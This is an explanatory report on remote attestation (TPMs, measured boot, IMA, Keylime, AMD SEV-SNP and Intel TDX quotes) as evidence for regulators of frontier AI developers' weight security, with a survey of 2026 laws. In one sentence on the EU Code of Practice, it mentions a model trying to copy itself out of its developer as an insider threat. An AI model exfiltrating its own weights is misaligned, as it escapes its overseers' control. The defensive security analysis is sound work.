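# Remote attestation of system configurations as evidence for regulators

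## What is remote attestation, and why would a regulator want it?

Remote attestation lets a computer show someone elsewhere what software it started with. As the computer starts up, it takes a cryptographic fingerprint of each piece of software before running it. A key inside the hardware signs the list of fingerprints. The person or program at the other end then checks the signature and compares the list with the expected one. Companies can use remote attestation to decide whether a laptop may join their network, or whether a server may have the key to a confidential database.

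Several laws now require frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable models, to explain how they protect their weight stores, and remote attestation might help with this. A weight store consists of the machines, key services and storage that hold a model's weights and release them for use. The weights are files of numbers, produced by training, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone who copies those files can run the model without paying for the training and without the developer's safeguards.

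Suppose a developer assures its regulator that its model weights are stored securely. The regulator can ask which machines can decrypt the weights, which software versions they run, who can log in, and what triggers an alarm. Those details would also help a thief, so the developer has a good reason to disclose little, but a developer with poor security can give the same reason. The regulator is then left with a written assurance, which is about as easy to write when it is false as when it is true.

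Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, describes the same problem in the activity logs of AI agents. An operator's log can be complete and correctly signed and still misdescribe the machine that produced it, because the software under suspicion wrote every line. Sokolov's proposed model is the flight data recorder, which the manufacturer seals and an investigator independent of the airline opens. Attestation works similarly, because the chip maker builds the signing component and the developer's software can't rewrite it. The comparison is slightly too favorable to attestation, since crash investigators get to hold the recorder while the server stays in the developer's building.

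### Hashes, signatures, certificates and trusted execution environments

The fingerprint is a hash. A hash function takes an input of any size, from a one-line settings file to a whole operating system, and computes a short, fixed-length string from it. The common function SHA-256 gives 256 bits, which people usually write as 64 hexadecimal digits. The same input always gives the same hash. Changing one character flips about half the bits unpredictably, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second input with the same hash. Two parties can therefore check that they hold the same file by comparing 64 digits, without either sending the file. When a machine records the hash of a piece of software or configuration before that software runs, engineers call the hash a measurement.

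A measurement doesn't describe the system's configuration, so nobody can tell by reading its digits whether the firewall is on. This is much of its appeal to a developer worried about disclosure, but it also means a regulator can't do much with a measurement alone.

A digital signature uses a pair of keys, a private one that the signer keeps and a public one that the signer publishes. Only the private key can produce a signature that the public key will verify, and the signature no longer verifies if the message is changed. In attestation, the message consists of the measurements, m, and a nonce, n, which is a new random number that the checker sends for each check. The machine returns m, n and Sign(k, H(m, n)), where H is the hash function and k is the machine's private key. An old signature stays mathematically valid, so without the nonce a machine could pass today's check with last year's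 record. The signed set of measurements and status fields is the machine's evidence.

The checker also has to know whose key it is looking at, so it needs a certificate, which is a signed statement from someone it already recognises that a given public key belongs to a given chip. The chip maker's signing key may have a certificate from a higher key, and so on up a chain, until the checker reaches a key that it accepts without further proof (a "trust anchor"). The root of trust is the combination of hardware, key and manufacturer that one has to accept before any of the signatures mean anything. As Sokolov concedes, attestation therefore moves the need for trust to the hardware vendor and whoever checks the evidence, but does not remove it.

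On many machines the signing component is a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a chip or firmware component that also stores the measurements. Newer server processors can also sign a measurement of the software loaded into a trusted execution environment (TEE), a region of the processor that the hardware isolates from the machine's administrators and the rest of its software, including the operating system. A TEE is designed so that software inside it can use decrypted weights that the machine's administrator cannot read.

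### Who does what

Most of the vocabulary comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical specifications. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023), which engineers usually call RFC 9334, defines a set of roles and the messages that pass between them. It is an informational document, not a standard, and it doesn't prescribe which chips or data formats to use.

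A regulator might want to know whether a server that stores model weights runs the exact software build that the developer's security team approved.

- The server is the **attester**, the machine whose state is in question. It produces the evidence.
- The chip maker is the **endorser**. It vouches that this chip can measure and sign reliably.
- Whoever built the approved software is the **reference value provider**, and supplies the measurements that the build should produce.
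- A program at an audit firm is the **verifier**. It checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate, checks the nonce, compares the measurements with the reference values and issues a verdict.
- The regulator is the **relying party**, and acts on the verdict, by closing the file or by asking questions.

The verifier and the relying party also each have an "owner", who writes the rules it applies. These owners are easy to overlook, but they matter a lot because a verifier applies whatever rules its owner gave it, and a system can pass under lax rules as well as strict ones.

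The regulator, as the relying party, can receive either a verdict on the server's evidence or the evidence itself. In the "passport" pattern, the server sends its evidence to the verifier, gets a verdict back and shows it to the regulator, which never handles the measurements. In the "background-check" pattern, the regulator receives the evidence and forwards it, unread, to the verifier. A developer that worries about leaks from the regulator's computers would probably prefer the passport pattern.

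Birkholz and colleagues list seven use cases, one of which is close to a regulator's. A manufacturer ships a machine-learning model inside its devices and wants to stop attackers, possibly including the customers, from seeing the model's details. The device attests to the manufacturer's server, which releases the model, or the key that decrypts it, only if the evidence passes. This is called attested key release. Here the model's owner does the checking and distrusts whoever has the hardware. None of the seven use cases covers a regulator's situation, in which the model's owner has the hardware, probably wrote some of the software, and wants to pass.

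The architecture also doesn't stop a developer from filling most of the roles itself. Birkholz and colleagues write that "the combination of roles and entities can be arbitrary", so the independence that makes a flight recorder useful depends on who assigns the roles. A developer could supply the reference values, run the verifier and send the regulator a long list of passes, all while using the architecture correctly. The regulator would then have learned little more than it did from the written assurance.

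### What the law asks for as of December 2026

Four legal texts and one bill bear on weight security.

| Text | Duty on weight security | Outside check | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Publish a framework describing how the developer secures its weights, and follow it | No compulsory audit | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Set a security goal against stated kinds of attacker, and meet it | European AI Office | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
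| New York RAISE Act | As in California, with a more detailed framework | No compulsory audit | In force from 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | Annual independent audit | In force from 1 January 2027, framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act (US House bill) | Publish and follow a framework that covers the security of nonpublic weights | Annual audit, plus a licensed verification organisation for the largest developers | Not law |

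California set the pattern with SB 53, whose main duties fall on companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have revenue above $500 million a year. These companies must publish a "frontier AI framework" that covers, among many other things, how they prevent unauthorised people from altering or transferring their models' weights. The statute makes a company's own promises binding, with a fine of up to $1 million for each violation, but sets no standard for how good the protection has to be. This gives a developer's lawyers some reason to prefer vague promises, since a precise one is easier to break.

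Illinois went further in July 2026 by enacting SB 315. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe it as the third state law of its kind, after California's and New York's, and the first to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The law firm Cooley, in *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), considers the law new because it requires independent verification instead of relying solely on documents that developers write themselves. Fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026).

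The developer must give the auditor whatever material is reasonably necessary, but it may require the auditor to read that material on its premises and may restrict copying. These statutory restrictions imply that the evidence would help a thief. The developer then sends the state a redacted report. The auditor checks only whether the developer did what its framework and the act required, and does not assess whether the framework would stop a competent thief.

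Incident reporting doesn't cover every theft of model weights. The enrolled text of SB 315, from the Illinois General Assembly, counts theft of weights as a "critical safety incident" only if it "results in death or bodily injury". A thief who copies the weights but doesn't use them has not met that definition. A regulator concerned with theft itself therefore has to look for evidence earlier, before the weights are stolen.

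European law comes closest to setting a standard. The AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models and for the physical infrastructure around them. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed, describes one way to comply. Each signatory defines a security goal by naming the kinds of attacker it will protect against, which must include at least insiders and non-state outsiders. The Code counts a model that tries to copy itself out of the company as an insider. Developers that have not signed, such as Meta, must show compliance by other means.

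The Code is also the only one of these texts that mentions attestation. Its measures for protecting unreleased weights include running them, where appropriate, in attested TEEs, though a signatory may substitute another measure that achieves the same objective. Attestation here is a safeguard inside the company, and the Code does not require anyone to send the resulting evidence to the AI Office. The three state laws call for a description of the developer's cybersecurity practices but prescribe no technique.

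The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would bring audits to the federal level on nearly the same terms as in Illinois, including the limits on note-taking and copying. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, the announcement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, co-sponsor Scott Peters presents the bill as an alternative to fifty different state regimes. The bill's larger innovation is the independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the Commerce Department. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the previous three years would have to retain one. This body would judge whether the developer's framework and risk mitigation are adequate, which is a harder question than the one the auditor answers. It would see unredacted material, report at least every six months and describe in each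 report any material limit on its access.

The bill's provisions on weight security, audits and verification organisations do not mention attestation either, but they leave room for it. The Commerce Department would write minimum requirements for frameworks, including weight security, and an applicant for a licence would have to submit the "benchmarks, technologies, metrics, and methodologies" it means to use. A verification organisation that determines, in light of new information, that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds must report this within seven days. Daily attestation evidence from the weight store would be one source of such information between visits, when it is hard to see where else it would come from.

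All this is still some way from being law. In September 2026, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed that the bill had been introduced on 23 July and referred to two House committees, with no action since. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported the same month that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. If the FRONTIER Act does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

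### Authentic evidence and secure configurations

The usual scale for security comes from RAND, an American research organisation. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024) defines five security levels by the attackers a system could probably withstand. A system at SL1 stops amateurs, and one at SL2 stops most professionals who are looking for an easy target. SL3 stops cybercrime syndicates and insiders. SL4 stops routine operations by the world's most capable hacking institutions, in practice mostly states, and SL5 stops those institutions' highest-priority operations. The Code's minimum goal is somewhere near SL3. A security level is a judgement about a whole organisation, including its staff, buildings and networks, and a chip can't measure all of that.

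People who say that a system has "passed attestation" often conflate two questions. The first is whether the evidence is authentic, meaning that genuine hardware produced it recently about the machine in question and nobody has altered it since. The second is whether the configuration it describes is secure, meaning that it would stop the attackers the developer claims to stop. Signatures, certificates and nonces help establish only authenticity. To judge security, somebody has to examine the software and settings behind the measurements. A badly defended server may produce flawless evidence, and a server with no means of producing evidence may still be well defended. Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that security requires a separate judgement near the start of RFC 9334, where they write of systems in a good state "for some value of 'good'".

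A small experiment by Sokolov makes the difference concrete. It used a software imitation of a TPM on one workstation, with a simplified verifier.

The evidence passed when it contained the expected measurements and a fresh nonce. Sokolov then changed one measurement to stand in for a swapped AI model. The valid signature still showed that the evidence was authentic, but the measurements no longer matched the reference values, which showed that the configuration was wrong. An old record failed when Sokolov replayed it against a new nonce, and a forged activity record failed even when presented with a valid signature. The TPM was an imitation, so the results show that the checking logic works, but not how hard real hardware is to fool.

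The experiment also left out the case where the reference state is itself insecure. The verifier compared each record with a state that Sokolov had saved beforehand and designated as good. If that state had included a default administrator password, the first run would still have passed.

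## How does a computer record and report the software it started with?

A server starts in stages. A small piece of code runs first and loads the firmware, which sets up the memory, disks and other hardware. The firmware loads a bootloader, which loads the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel then unpacks an initial file system, a small bundle of programs that unlocks the real disks and starts everything else.

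Malware that gets into any of these stages can control all the later ones, including any software that reports on the machine's health. *Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules* (Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay, 2024, RFC 9683) calls this the "Lying Endpoint" problem. Its guidance is for routers, switches and firewalls, but the method is much the same on a server.

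### Measured boot and secure boot

In measured boot, each stage hashes the next one and sends the hash to the TPM before handing over control.

1. The first code to run measures the firmware.
2. The firmware measures its own settings and the bootloader.
3. The bootloader measures the kernel.
4. The bootloader or the kernel, depending on the version, measures the initial file system.

By the time a malicious bootloader runs, the firmware has already recorded its hash, and the bootloader can't take it back.

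No earlier stage can measure the first code that runs. If someone replaced it, the replacement could send the TPM the hash of the original firmware and load something else. Fedorkow and colleagues stress that neither the TPM nor its supplier can guarantee this code. The guarantee has to come from elsewhere, such as memory that nobody can rewrite or a separate management chip that checks the firmware before loading it.

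Measured boot records the software a computer starts with but doesn't block any of it. A server with a malicious bootloader starts normally, and people will discover the problem only if somebody checks the record. With secure boot, the firmware checks the bootloader's digital signature against keys stored in the machine and normally halts if the signature matches none of them.

Secure boot accepts any software with the right signature. *Attestation Security*, part of the documentation for the open-source verifier Keylime, explains that an attacker can swap in an old bootloader with a known flaw, and the firmware will run it because the operating system's vendor once signed it. Vendors can't easily revoke the signing keys without preventing many machines from starting. A measurement identifies one exact build, so a verifier with an up-to-date list of reference values would reject the old bootloader.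 A machine that uses both secure boot and measurement also measures its secure boot keys and settings, so a verifier can see what the firmware would have accepted.

### The extend rule

The TPM keeps the measurements in platform configuration registers (PCRs), of which it usually has 24. Each register holds only one hash, although a single register may have to account for thousands of measurements. The TPM therefore combines each new measurement with what the register already contains:

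PCR_new = H(PCR_old || digest)

Here H is the hash function, digest is the new measurement, and || means "joined end to end". Engineers call this operation extending the register. Software has no command for writing a chosen value into the registers that record the boot. It can only extend them or restart the machine, which clears them.

Real hashes are too long to follow by eye, so this example uses a toy version with two digits. H joins the old register value and the new digest, in that order, into a four-digit number, divides it by 97 and keeps the remainder. The approved firmware has the digest 41, the bootloader 18 and the kernel 73, and all three go into one register that starts at 00. The firmware gives 0041, which leaves a remainder of 41. The bootloader then gives 4118, which leaves 44, and the kernel gives 4473, which leaves 11.

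| What happens | After first digest | After second | After third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved software: 41, 18, 73 | 41 | 44 | 11 |
| Same digests in a different order: 41, 73, 18 | 41 | 02 | 24 |
| Altered bootloader: 41, 60, 73 | 41 | 86 | 40 |

The second row uses the same three digests with the last two swapped, and the final value is different. The final value therefore depends on both the software and its order.

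In the third row, an attacker has altered the bootloader, and the firmware has recorded its digest, 60, before running it. The attacker now controls the machine and wants the register to end at 11, but sending the genuine kernel's digest leaves it at 40. With a hash this weak, the attacker could soon find a digest that works, 44 (8644 leaves 11), but the same search is infeasible with SHA-256.

The attacker's other option is to clear the registers and start again. Fedorkow and colleagues therefore require that any reset of the registers also restart the machine from the first code it runs. Some attacks on TPMs get around this requirement.

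In practice the measurements go into several registers, so that an update to one kind of software leaves the others unchanged. Fedorkow and colleagues give the usual allocation:

| Registers | What they record |
|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | Firmware, and its settings |
| 2 and 3 | Drivers for add-in devices, and their settings |
| 4 and 5 | Bootloader, and its settings |
| 6 | Whatever the hardware vendor chooses |
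| 7 | Secure boot keys and settings |
| 8 and 9 | Measurements by the bootloader, including parts of the operating system |
| 10 | Measurements by the running operating system |

### The event log

A final value of 11 doesn't identify the software that produced it, so the machine also keeps an event log. The log lists each measurement, the register it went into and a description of what was measured. It is stored unsigned in ordinary memory or storage. A verifier checks the log by replaying it. The verifier starts from the register's initial value, extends it with each logged digest in turn, and compares the result with the value that the TPM signed.

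If the server with the altered bootloader sends a false log containing 41, 18 and 73, the replay gives 11. The TPM signed 40, so the verifier rejects the log. If the server sends the true log, the replay gives 40, but the log's value for the bootloader, 60, is not a reference value for any approved bootloader, so the verifier still detects the unapproved software.

A successful replay shows that the log matches what the TPM received, but not that the TPM received a measurement of everything that ran. Keylime points out that the TPM checks neither whether an entry is true nor which program sent it. If a bootloader launched a second, hidden kernel without measuring it, the log and the registers would still agree. However, the firmware measured that bootloader, so a careful verifier can defend against this by accepting only bootloaders known to measure what they launch. Someone therefore has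 to examine how a bootloader behaves before its hash goes on the approved list.

On real systems, the main event log does not always contain every measurement. In *TPMSpy*, Lacko and Švenda (2026) placed a relay between a virtual machine and a software TPM, recorded every command, and compared the commands with the machine's event log. They focused on systemd, the program that starts services on most Linux distributions, and ran 1,000 boots with each version from 245 to 258. The main event log matched the recorded commands where it was supposed to. However, some of systemd's later measurements were in a separate file, so a verifier that requested only the main log could not have replayed the affected registers.

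Lacko and Švenda also found measurements that didn't match the documentation. From 2016, systemd's bootloader measured the kernel command line (the options it passes to the kernel), but the project didn't document this until 2021. On one version of Fedora, an expected measurement of the same options was missing. These options can turn security features off, so a regulator would want to know whether the record includes them. They conclude that each system needs its own analysis, and concede that their tool can't detect software that the machine never measured.

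### What is in a quote?

To collect the record, the verifier sends the machine a nonce and a list of registers. The TPM replies with a quote, which in the current version of the standard, TPM 2.0, has these main parts:

- The **register selection** lists the PCRs that the quote covers. The verifier has to check it, because a perfectly valid quote might leave out the register that contains the problem.
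- The **PCR digest** is a single hash of the values in the selected registers.
- The **nonce** is the one that the verifier has just sent.
- The **clock and reset counters** help a verifier to notice that the machine has restarted since the last quote.
- The **signature** covers everything above. The TPM computes it internally with its attestation key, and the private half of that key never leaves the TPM.

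The attestation key signs only data that the TPM produced. If the TPM used a general-purpose signing key, malware could write a false quote and have the TPM sign it like any other message.

The manufacturer usually certifies a TPM's unique endorsement key as belonging to a genuine TPM. But a TPM can't sign quotes with its endorsement key, as *Peacock* (2026) explains. It signs them with a separate attestation key, so the verifier has to establish that both keys belong to the same TPM. A common method is to encrypt a secret so that the TPM will release it only if it holds both keys, then check that the machine returns the secret.

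This still doesn't identify the server. The Trusted Computing Group, the industry body that writes the TPM standard, deliberately left information about the surrounding machine out of the endorsement certificate. A regulator could therefore know that a genuine TPM signed a quote but not which server the TPM is in, and a compromised server in the weight store might pass on a quote from a clean one. Fedorkow and colleagues deal with this by requiring the equipment maker to install certificates that link the attestation key to the machine's serial number. Otherwise the owner has to keep an inventory of which TPM is in which machine, and the regulator has to trust it.

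Rented virtual machines are harder to verify, because their TPM is usually software that the cloud provider runs. Keylime notes that virtual TPMs have no certification programme, so the customer typically has only the provider's word that a virtual TPM follows the standard.

Once the verifier has the quote and the log, it can make its checks in the following order, adapted from Fedorkow and colleagues.

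1. Check that the certificates connect the attestation key to a manufacturer the verifier accepts, and to the machine in question.
2. Check the signature on the quote.
3. Check that the nonce is the one just sent, and that the quote covers the requested registers.
4. Replay the log and compare the result with the signed PCR digest.
5. Compare the log entries with the reference values, and apply the verifier's rules to anything that doesn't match.
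6. Check that the reply came back within the time limit.

If any check fails, the verifier should not trust the machine. The comparison with reference values checks the software itself, and the other checks establish that the evidence is authentic. If a register holds a known good value, the verifier can skip the log for that register. This lets a developer disclose less, since a log can reveal which software versions a server runs.

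### Files opened after boot

The program that decrypts model weights probably starts well after the kernel, when measured boot has finished. Linux can continue the record with its Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA), which researchers proposed in 2004. Before a program runs or reads a file that IMA's policy covers, the kernel hashes the file, adds the hash to a list and extends PCR 10.

The policy determines how much the log reveals. In *Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* (2019), which describes servers that customers rent whole, the policy covered every program that ran and every file read by root, the administrator account with unlimited rights. A narrower policy would produce a shorter log with less to object to, so a regulator would need to know the policy as well as the result.

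Verifying an IMA log takes more work than verifying the boot. Once an operating system is running, many programs start in no fixed order, so PCR 10 may never have the same final value twice. The verifier has to replay the log and look up each entry in an allowlist of approved files.

IMA also records a file as it was when a program opened it, and the file may change later. Any program with access to the TPM can add false entries, although it can't remove true ones. IMA is part of the kernel, so it has the kernel's weaknesses, and *PDRIMA* (2025) finds the same limitation in the later extensions of IMA. An attacker who takes over the kernel after it has started may be able to avoid leaving any trace in the log. The kernel therefore belongs to the trusted computing base, which is the hardware, firmware and software whose failure would make the evidence false.

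### Keylime in practice

Keylime does all this with ordinary TPMs and Linux servers. Charles Munson and Nabil Schear created it at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, according to the trade association AFCEA, and it is now a project of the Cloud Native Computing Foundation. *PRA-TLS* (Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) describes its four parts. An agent on each server collects quotes and logs. A registrar records each server's keys and confirms that its attestation key and endorsement key belong together. A verifier checks the evidence. Administrators manage the system with a command-line tool called the tenant.

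The verifier keeps requesting new quotes while the server runs. If one fails verification, Keylime can revoke the server's network and disk-encryption keys, which isolates it. A developer could use the same arrangement to cut a suspicious server off from its weight store.

Speed does not seem to be a serious obstacle. *TPM-Attest* (2026) reports that Keylime takes about 12 seconds for a first attestation and less than 3 for repeats. In the 2019 bare-metal study, the researchers ran a script that was missing from the allowlist, and Keylime could detect such violations in under a second. They also compiled the Linux kernel, a deliberately harsh test because it opens and runs so many files, and saw no noticeable slowdown with IMA measuring all of the activity. According to the project's annual review (2022), IBM was already running Keylime in production on its cloud, at a growing scale.

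Keylime itself can also fail. In November 2025, CIRCL (2025) listed a flaw that let an attacker take over an existing server's identity by registering a different TPM under that server's identifier. Red Hat rated the flaw "Important". A regulator that relies on Keylime's verdicts has to ask who keeps Keylime patched as well as who writes its policy.

An auditor who reviews the records once a year would also want to recheck old verdicts. Red Hat's *Keylime’s durable attestation makes security auditable* (2023) proposes keeping the attestation policies and the links between keys in a tamper-resistant public ledger, alongside the stored evidence. The auditor could then repeat a check from last March with the policy that applied then. If someone had compromised the registrar in the meantime, the ledger would help the auditor work out which records depended on the registrar.

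### Updates and false alarms

Ordinary maintenance causes more trouble than speed does. A security patch looks like tampering until the verifier has the new reference values. New firmware changes register 0, a new bootloader changes register 4, and a routine package update can change many of the entries behind register 10. An update can also move a measurement to a different register, as when systemd's bootloader switched from register 8 to register 12 in version 251. A verifier with the old rules would find one measurement missing and another in the wrong place, although nothing was wrong with the machine.

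Margie Ruffin and colleagues at the University of Illinois and IBM Research studied Keylime in *Towards Continuous Integrity Attestation and Its Challenges in Practice*, a conference paper (IEEE, 2025). According to Sasaki and colleagues, the experiments showed that unexpected operating system updates made attestation fail on healthy machines. Ruffin's team also found five vulnerabilities that let an attacker avoid detection by IMA. Regenerating the verifier's policy as the software changes reduces these problems.

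False alarms can put working machines out of use. Some machines "seal" their disk key to particular register values, so the TPM releases the key only when the registers match. After an unplanned change, such a machine may be unable to unlock its disk. The Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) warns that AI supercomputers have almost no spare components and that one bad attestation signal can lead to hardware worth millions being wrongly condemned. The group exists partly to promote this technology, so it has little reason to exaggerate the drawbacks.

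For a regulator, the main danger is that false alarms hide real ones. Suppose a developer patches 200 servers on Tuesday, but the new reference values don't reach the verifier until Wednesday. The regulator gets 200 failures and has no quick way to tell whether one of them came from an intruder rather than the patch. The developer can avoid most of these false alarms by registering the new values before installing the patch, but waiting to install is riskiest when the patch fixes an urgent security flaw.

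The developer may also be tempted to reduce alarms by checking fewer files. Keylime's *Runtime Integrity Monitoring* describes an option for excluding files from the policy, so that the verifier no longer checks their hashes. This has legitimate uses, since some files change constantly, but a regulator reviewing a year of uninterrupted passes would probably learn more from the list of excluded files than from the passes.

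### Memory in use

Even a perfect record of the boot doesn't protect the model's weights while the server is using them. Encryption protects weights on disk and in transit, but a server normally has to decrypt them into memory before it can run the model. The operating system and any administrator with sufficient rights can then read them. A TPM doesn't encrypt the server's memory or restrict who can read it. If an administrator copied the weights with an approved debugging tool, IMA might log that the tool had run, but the entry would look legitimate and the copy would succeed.

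Preventing this requires a TEE, which AMD, Intel and NVIDIA now build into some of their processors (Spina, Warner and colleagues, *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments*, 2026).

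## What do confidential-computing processors and GPUs attest?

One server can run several virtual machines (VMs), each with its own operating system. A program called the hypervisor starts them and divides the processor and memory among them. The hypervisor, and any administrator who controls it, can normally read everything in a VM's memory. A confidential VM runs as a TEE, so the processor hides its memory from the hypervisor and the rest of the host's software. AMD's version is called SEV-SNP, and Intel's is called TDX.

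### What a confidential VM adds to a TPM

A TPM records the host's software, and the verifier must decide whether to trust it. With a confidential VM, the verifier shouldn't need to trust most of that software. In Intel's white paper on TDX, only the processor and a few pieces of Intel software are trusted. The hypervisor, the BIOS, other firmware, attached devices and the machine's administrator are all untrusted.

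The processor enforces this partly through encryption. Under TDX, it encrypts each confidential VM's memory with a separate random key, which it generates itself and no software can read. A hypervisor that tries to read the memory gets a fixed pattern. If someone alters the memory, the VM's next read fails an integrity check and the VM stops. The host can still shut the VM down, which Intel doesn't try to prevent, and physical attacks on the server are a separate problem.

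A confidential VM also shares some memory with the host, which it needs to reach disks and networks. If the software inside the VM copied decrypted weights there, the host could read them. A verifier therefore has to know which software the VM is running, as well as that the processor is encrypting the VM's private memory.

The processor package that runs the VM also measures it and signs the result. This is an improvement on a TPM quote, which doesn't show which server the TPM is in.

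Intel presents TDX mainly as a way for cloud customers to protect their data from the cloud provider. A frontier developer with its own data centres is both the customer and the provider. The isolation can still keep out a rogue administrator or an intruder who has taken over the host, but the developer chooses the software inside the VM.

### The AMD SEV-SNP report

AMD's firmware specification describes how the chip measures a confidential VM as it starts:

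1. The hypervisor asks the chip's security processor, a small separate processor that runs AMD's firmware, to launch a VM. The security processor begins a running hash.
2. The hypervisor hands over the VM's initial memory contents in pieces. The security processor encrypts each piece and adds it to the hash.
3. The hypervisor ends the launch, and the security processor stores the final hash as the launch measurement.

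The VM can't run until this is finished. The hypervisor chooses what to load, but it can't add or change anything without changing the measurement.

Software inside the VM can then request a report at any time. The hypervisor carries the request and the reply, but it can't read them, or alter them without detection. The main fields are:

| Field | Contents | Who chooses the value |
|---|---|---|
| MEASUREMENT | Launch measurement | Nobody; the security processor computes it |
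| POLICY | Rules for the VM, including whether the host may debug it | The VM's owner, at launch |
| REPORTED_TCB and three related fields | Versions of AMD's firmware and microcode | The security processor, though the host can lower the reported version |
| CHIP_ID | The chip's unique identifier, or zeros if a masking setting is on | Nobody; it comes from the chip |
| REPORT_DATA | 64 bytes for a nonce or the hash of a key | Software inside the VM |
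| HOST_DATA | 32 bytes for any purpose | The hypervisor, at launch |
| ID_KEY_DIGEST | Hash of the key with which the owner signed the expected measurement, if the owner did so | The VM's owner |
| SIGNATURE | Signature over the rest of the report | Nobody; the security processor computes it |

The signature covers HOST_DATA even though the hypervisor could have put anything there. A signed field isn't necessarily a measurement, so a regulator has to know which fields the hardware computed and which it copied.

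The **debug bit** in the policy may be the most important part of the report after the measurement. If it is 1, the hypervisor can decrypt the VM's memory with a debugging command. The report would still have a valid signature and could have the correct launch measurement, so a verifier that checked only those two would pass a machine whose host can read the weights. The policy can't change during the VM's lifetime, so checking the bit once per launch is enough.

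Another policy bit allows a migration agent, a second confidential VM that can move the first to another machine. AMD counts the agent as part of the first VM's trusted computing base and advises verifiers to check the agent's report as well.

AMD's attestation report includes several firmware versions because AMD lets the host replace the firmware while VMs are running. The current version is the one now installed. The committed version is the oldest one the host can go back to. The launch version shows whether the VM started under older firmware, which might have had a flaw. The host sets the reported version and can make its firmware look older than it is, but the firmware prevents it from reporting a version newer than the installed one.

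The reported version also determines the **signing key**. Edgeless Systems' *AMD SEV-SNP attestation* explains that the chip derives its Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) from a secret unique to the chip and the version numbers of four components: the security processor's bootloader, its operating system, the SNP firmware and the microcode. A firmware update therefore gives the chip a new key. The verifier sends the chip's identifier and the version numbers to an AMD website, which returns a certificate for that key. AMD's root key certifies an intermediate key, which certifies the VCEK, and the VCEK signs the report.

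The host can also load a different key, the VLEK, for the firmware to sign with. AMD describes only the VCEK as unique to a chip, so a regulator that wants to tell machines apart should check which key signed the report.

A nonce in the REPORT_DATA field shows that the report is fresh. The field can also hold the hash of a public key whose private half exists only in the VM's encrypted memory, so anyone who encrypts a message with that public key knows that only this VM can read it. Without the key hash, a dishonest host could show the verifier a report from a good VM and then connect the verifier to a bad one. The hypervisor can also request reports about a VM, but the firmware fills REPORT_DATA with zeros in those reports, so they can't carry a nonce.

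The launch measurement covers only what the hypervisor initially loaded, which may be little more than the virtual machine's firmware. AMD's setup guide lists OVMF, an open-source VM firmware, as necessary for validating the kernel, the initial file system and the kernel command line. The attestation report has no registers to record anything that starts later.

A virtual TPM can fill this gap. Customers usually have to trust the cloud provider about how a virtual TPM behaves. But SEV-SNP divides a confidential VM into four privilege levels, and Spina and colleagues describe a service module that runs the virtual TPM at the highest level, with the operating system below it. If the hypervisor loads that module at launch, the launch measurement covers the virtual TPM's code, so the verifier can check that code like any other software.

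### The Intel TDX quote

Intel built registers for later measurements into TDX. Intel's manual for its quoting software lists the contents of a quote, of which these matter most:

- **MRTD** is the hash of the VM's initial memory contents, like AMD's launch measurement.
- **RTMR0 to RTMR3** are four registers that software inside the VM extends as it loads more code, much as it would extend a TPM's PCRs.
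- **MRSEAM** is the hash of the TDX module, the Intel software that stands between the hypervisor and the confidential VMs. A separate field gives the security versions of TDX's components.
- **TDATTRIBUTES** includes the debug bit. In debug mode the host can read the VM's private memory, and Intel's instructions are to treat such a VM as untrusted.
- **REPORTDATA** has 64 free bytes, as on AMD.

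The manual doesn't specify what goes into each RTMR, so the verifier has to know which convention the VM's builder used. For example, Phala, a company that rents out confidential VMs, uses RTMR0 to RTMR2 for the operating system's boot chain and RTMR3 for the application and its key service.

Three further fields, MRCONFIGID, MROWNER and MROWNERCONFIG, hold identifiers that people chose, although their names suggest measurements. An owner field containing the developer's name would therefore prove very little.

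Producing a quote takes more steps than on AMD:

1. Software inside the VM gives the TDX module its 64 bytes.
2. The module adds the measurements and has the processor create a report. The processor protects the report with a code that only the same processor can check.
3. The VM sends the report, through the hypervisor, to the quoting enclave. This is a small TEE on the same machine that runs Intel's signing software.
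4. The enclave has the processor check the code, then signs the report, which becomes a quote that anyone can verify.

The enclave generates its own attestation key, so the verifier needs a reason to trust that key. The processor's Provisioning Certification Key (PCK) signs a statement that identifies the enclave and contains a hash of the attestation key. An Intel intermediate authority certifies the PCK, and Intel's root key certifies the intermediate authority.

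AMD builds the firmware version into the signing key. Intel publishes lists of security versions, and the verifier compares the quote with them. Intel's verification library can return eleven results. Three are outright failures (an invalid signature, a revoked key and an unspecified error), one is a clean pass, and the relying party decides whether to accept the other seven. For instance, "out of date" means that the machine lacks a security patch. "Relaunch advised" means that someone patched TDX while the VM was running, so the VM's secrets may have been exposed before the patch.

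A regulator would have to decide which of these results count as compliance. If it accepted only clean passes, every new Intel patch could put much of a developer's fleet out of compliance until the developer installed it. If it accepted "out of date" results with no deadline, the developer would have little reason to install patches quickly.

The verifier's own inputs also need checking. Intel's lists have expiry dates, but the library doesn't return an error when a list has expired. It compares the expiry dates with a date that the caller supplies and reports the result separately. A developer that ran its own verifier with last year's lists and last year's date could get a clean pass on a machine with a flaw that Intel discovered this spring. Intel's strict policy therefore calls for a trusted source of the current time.

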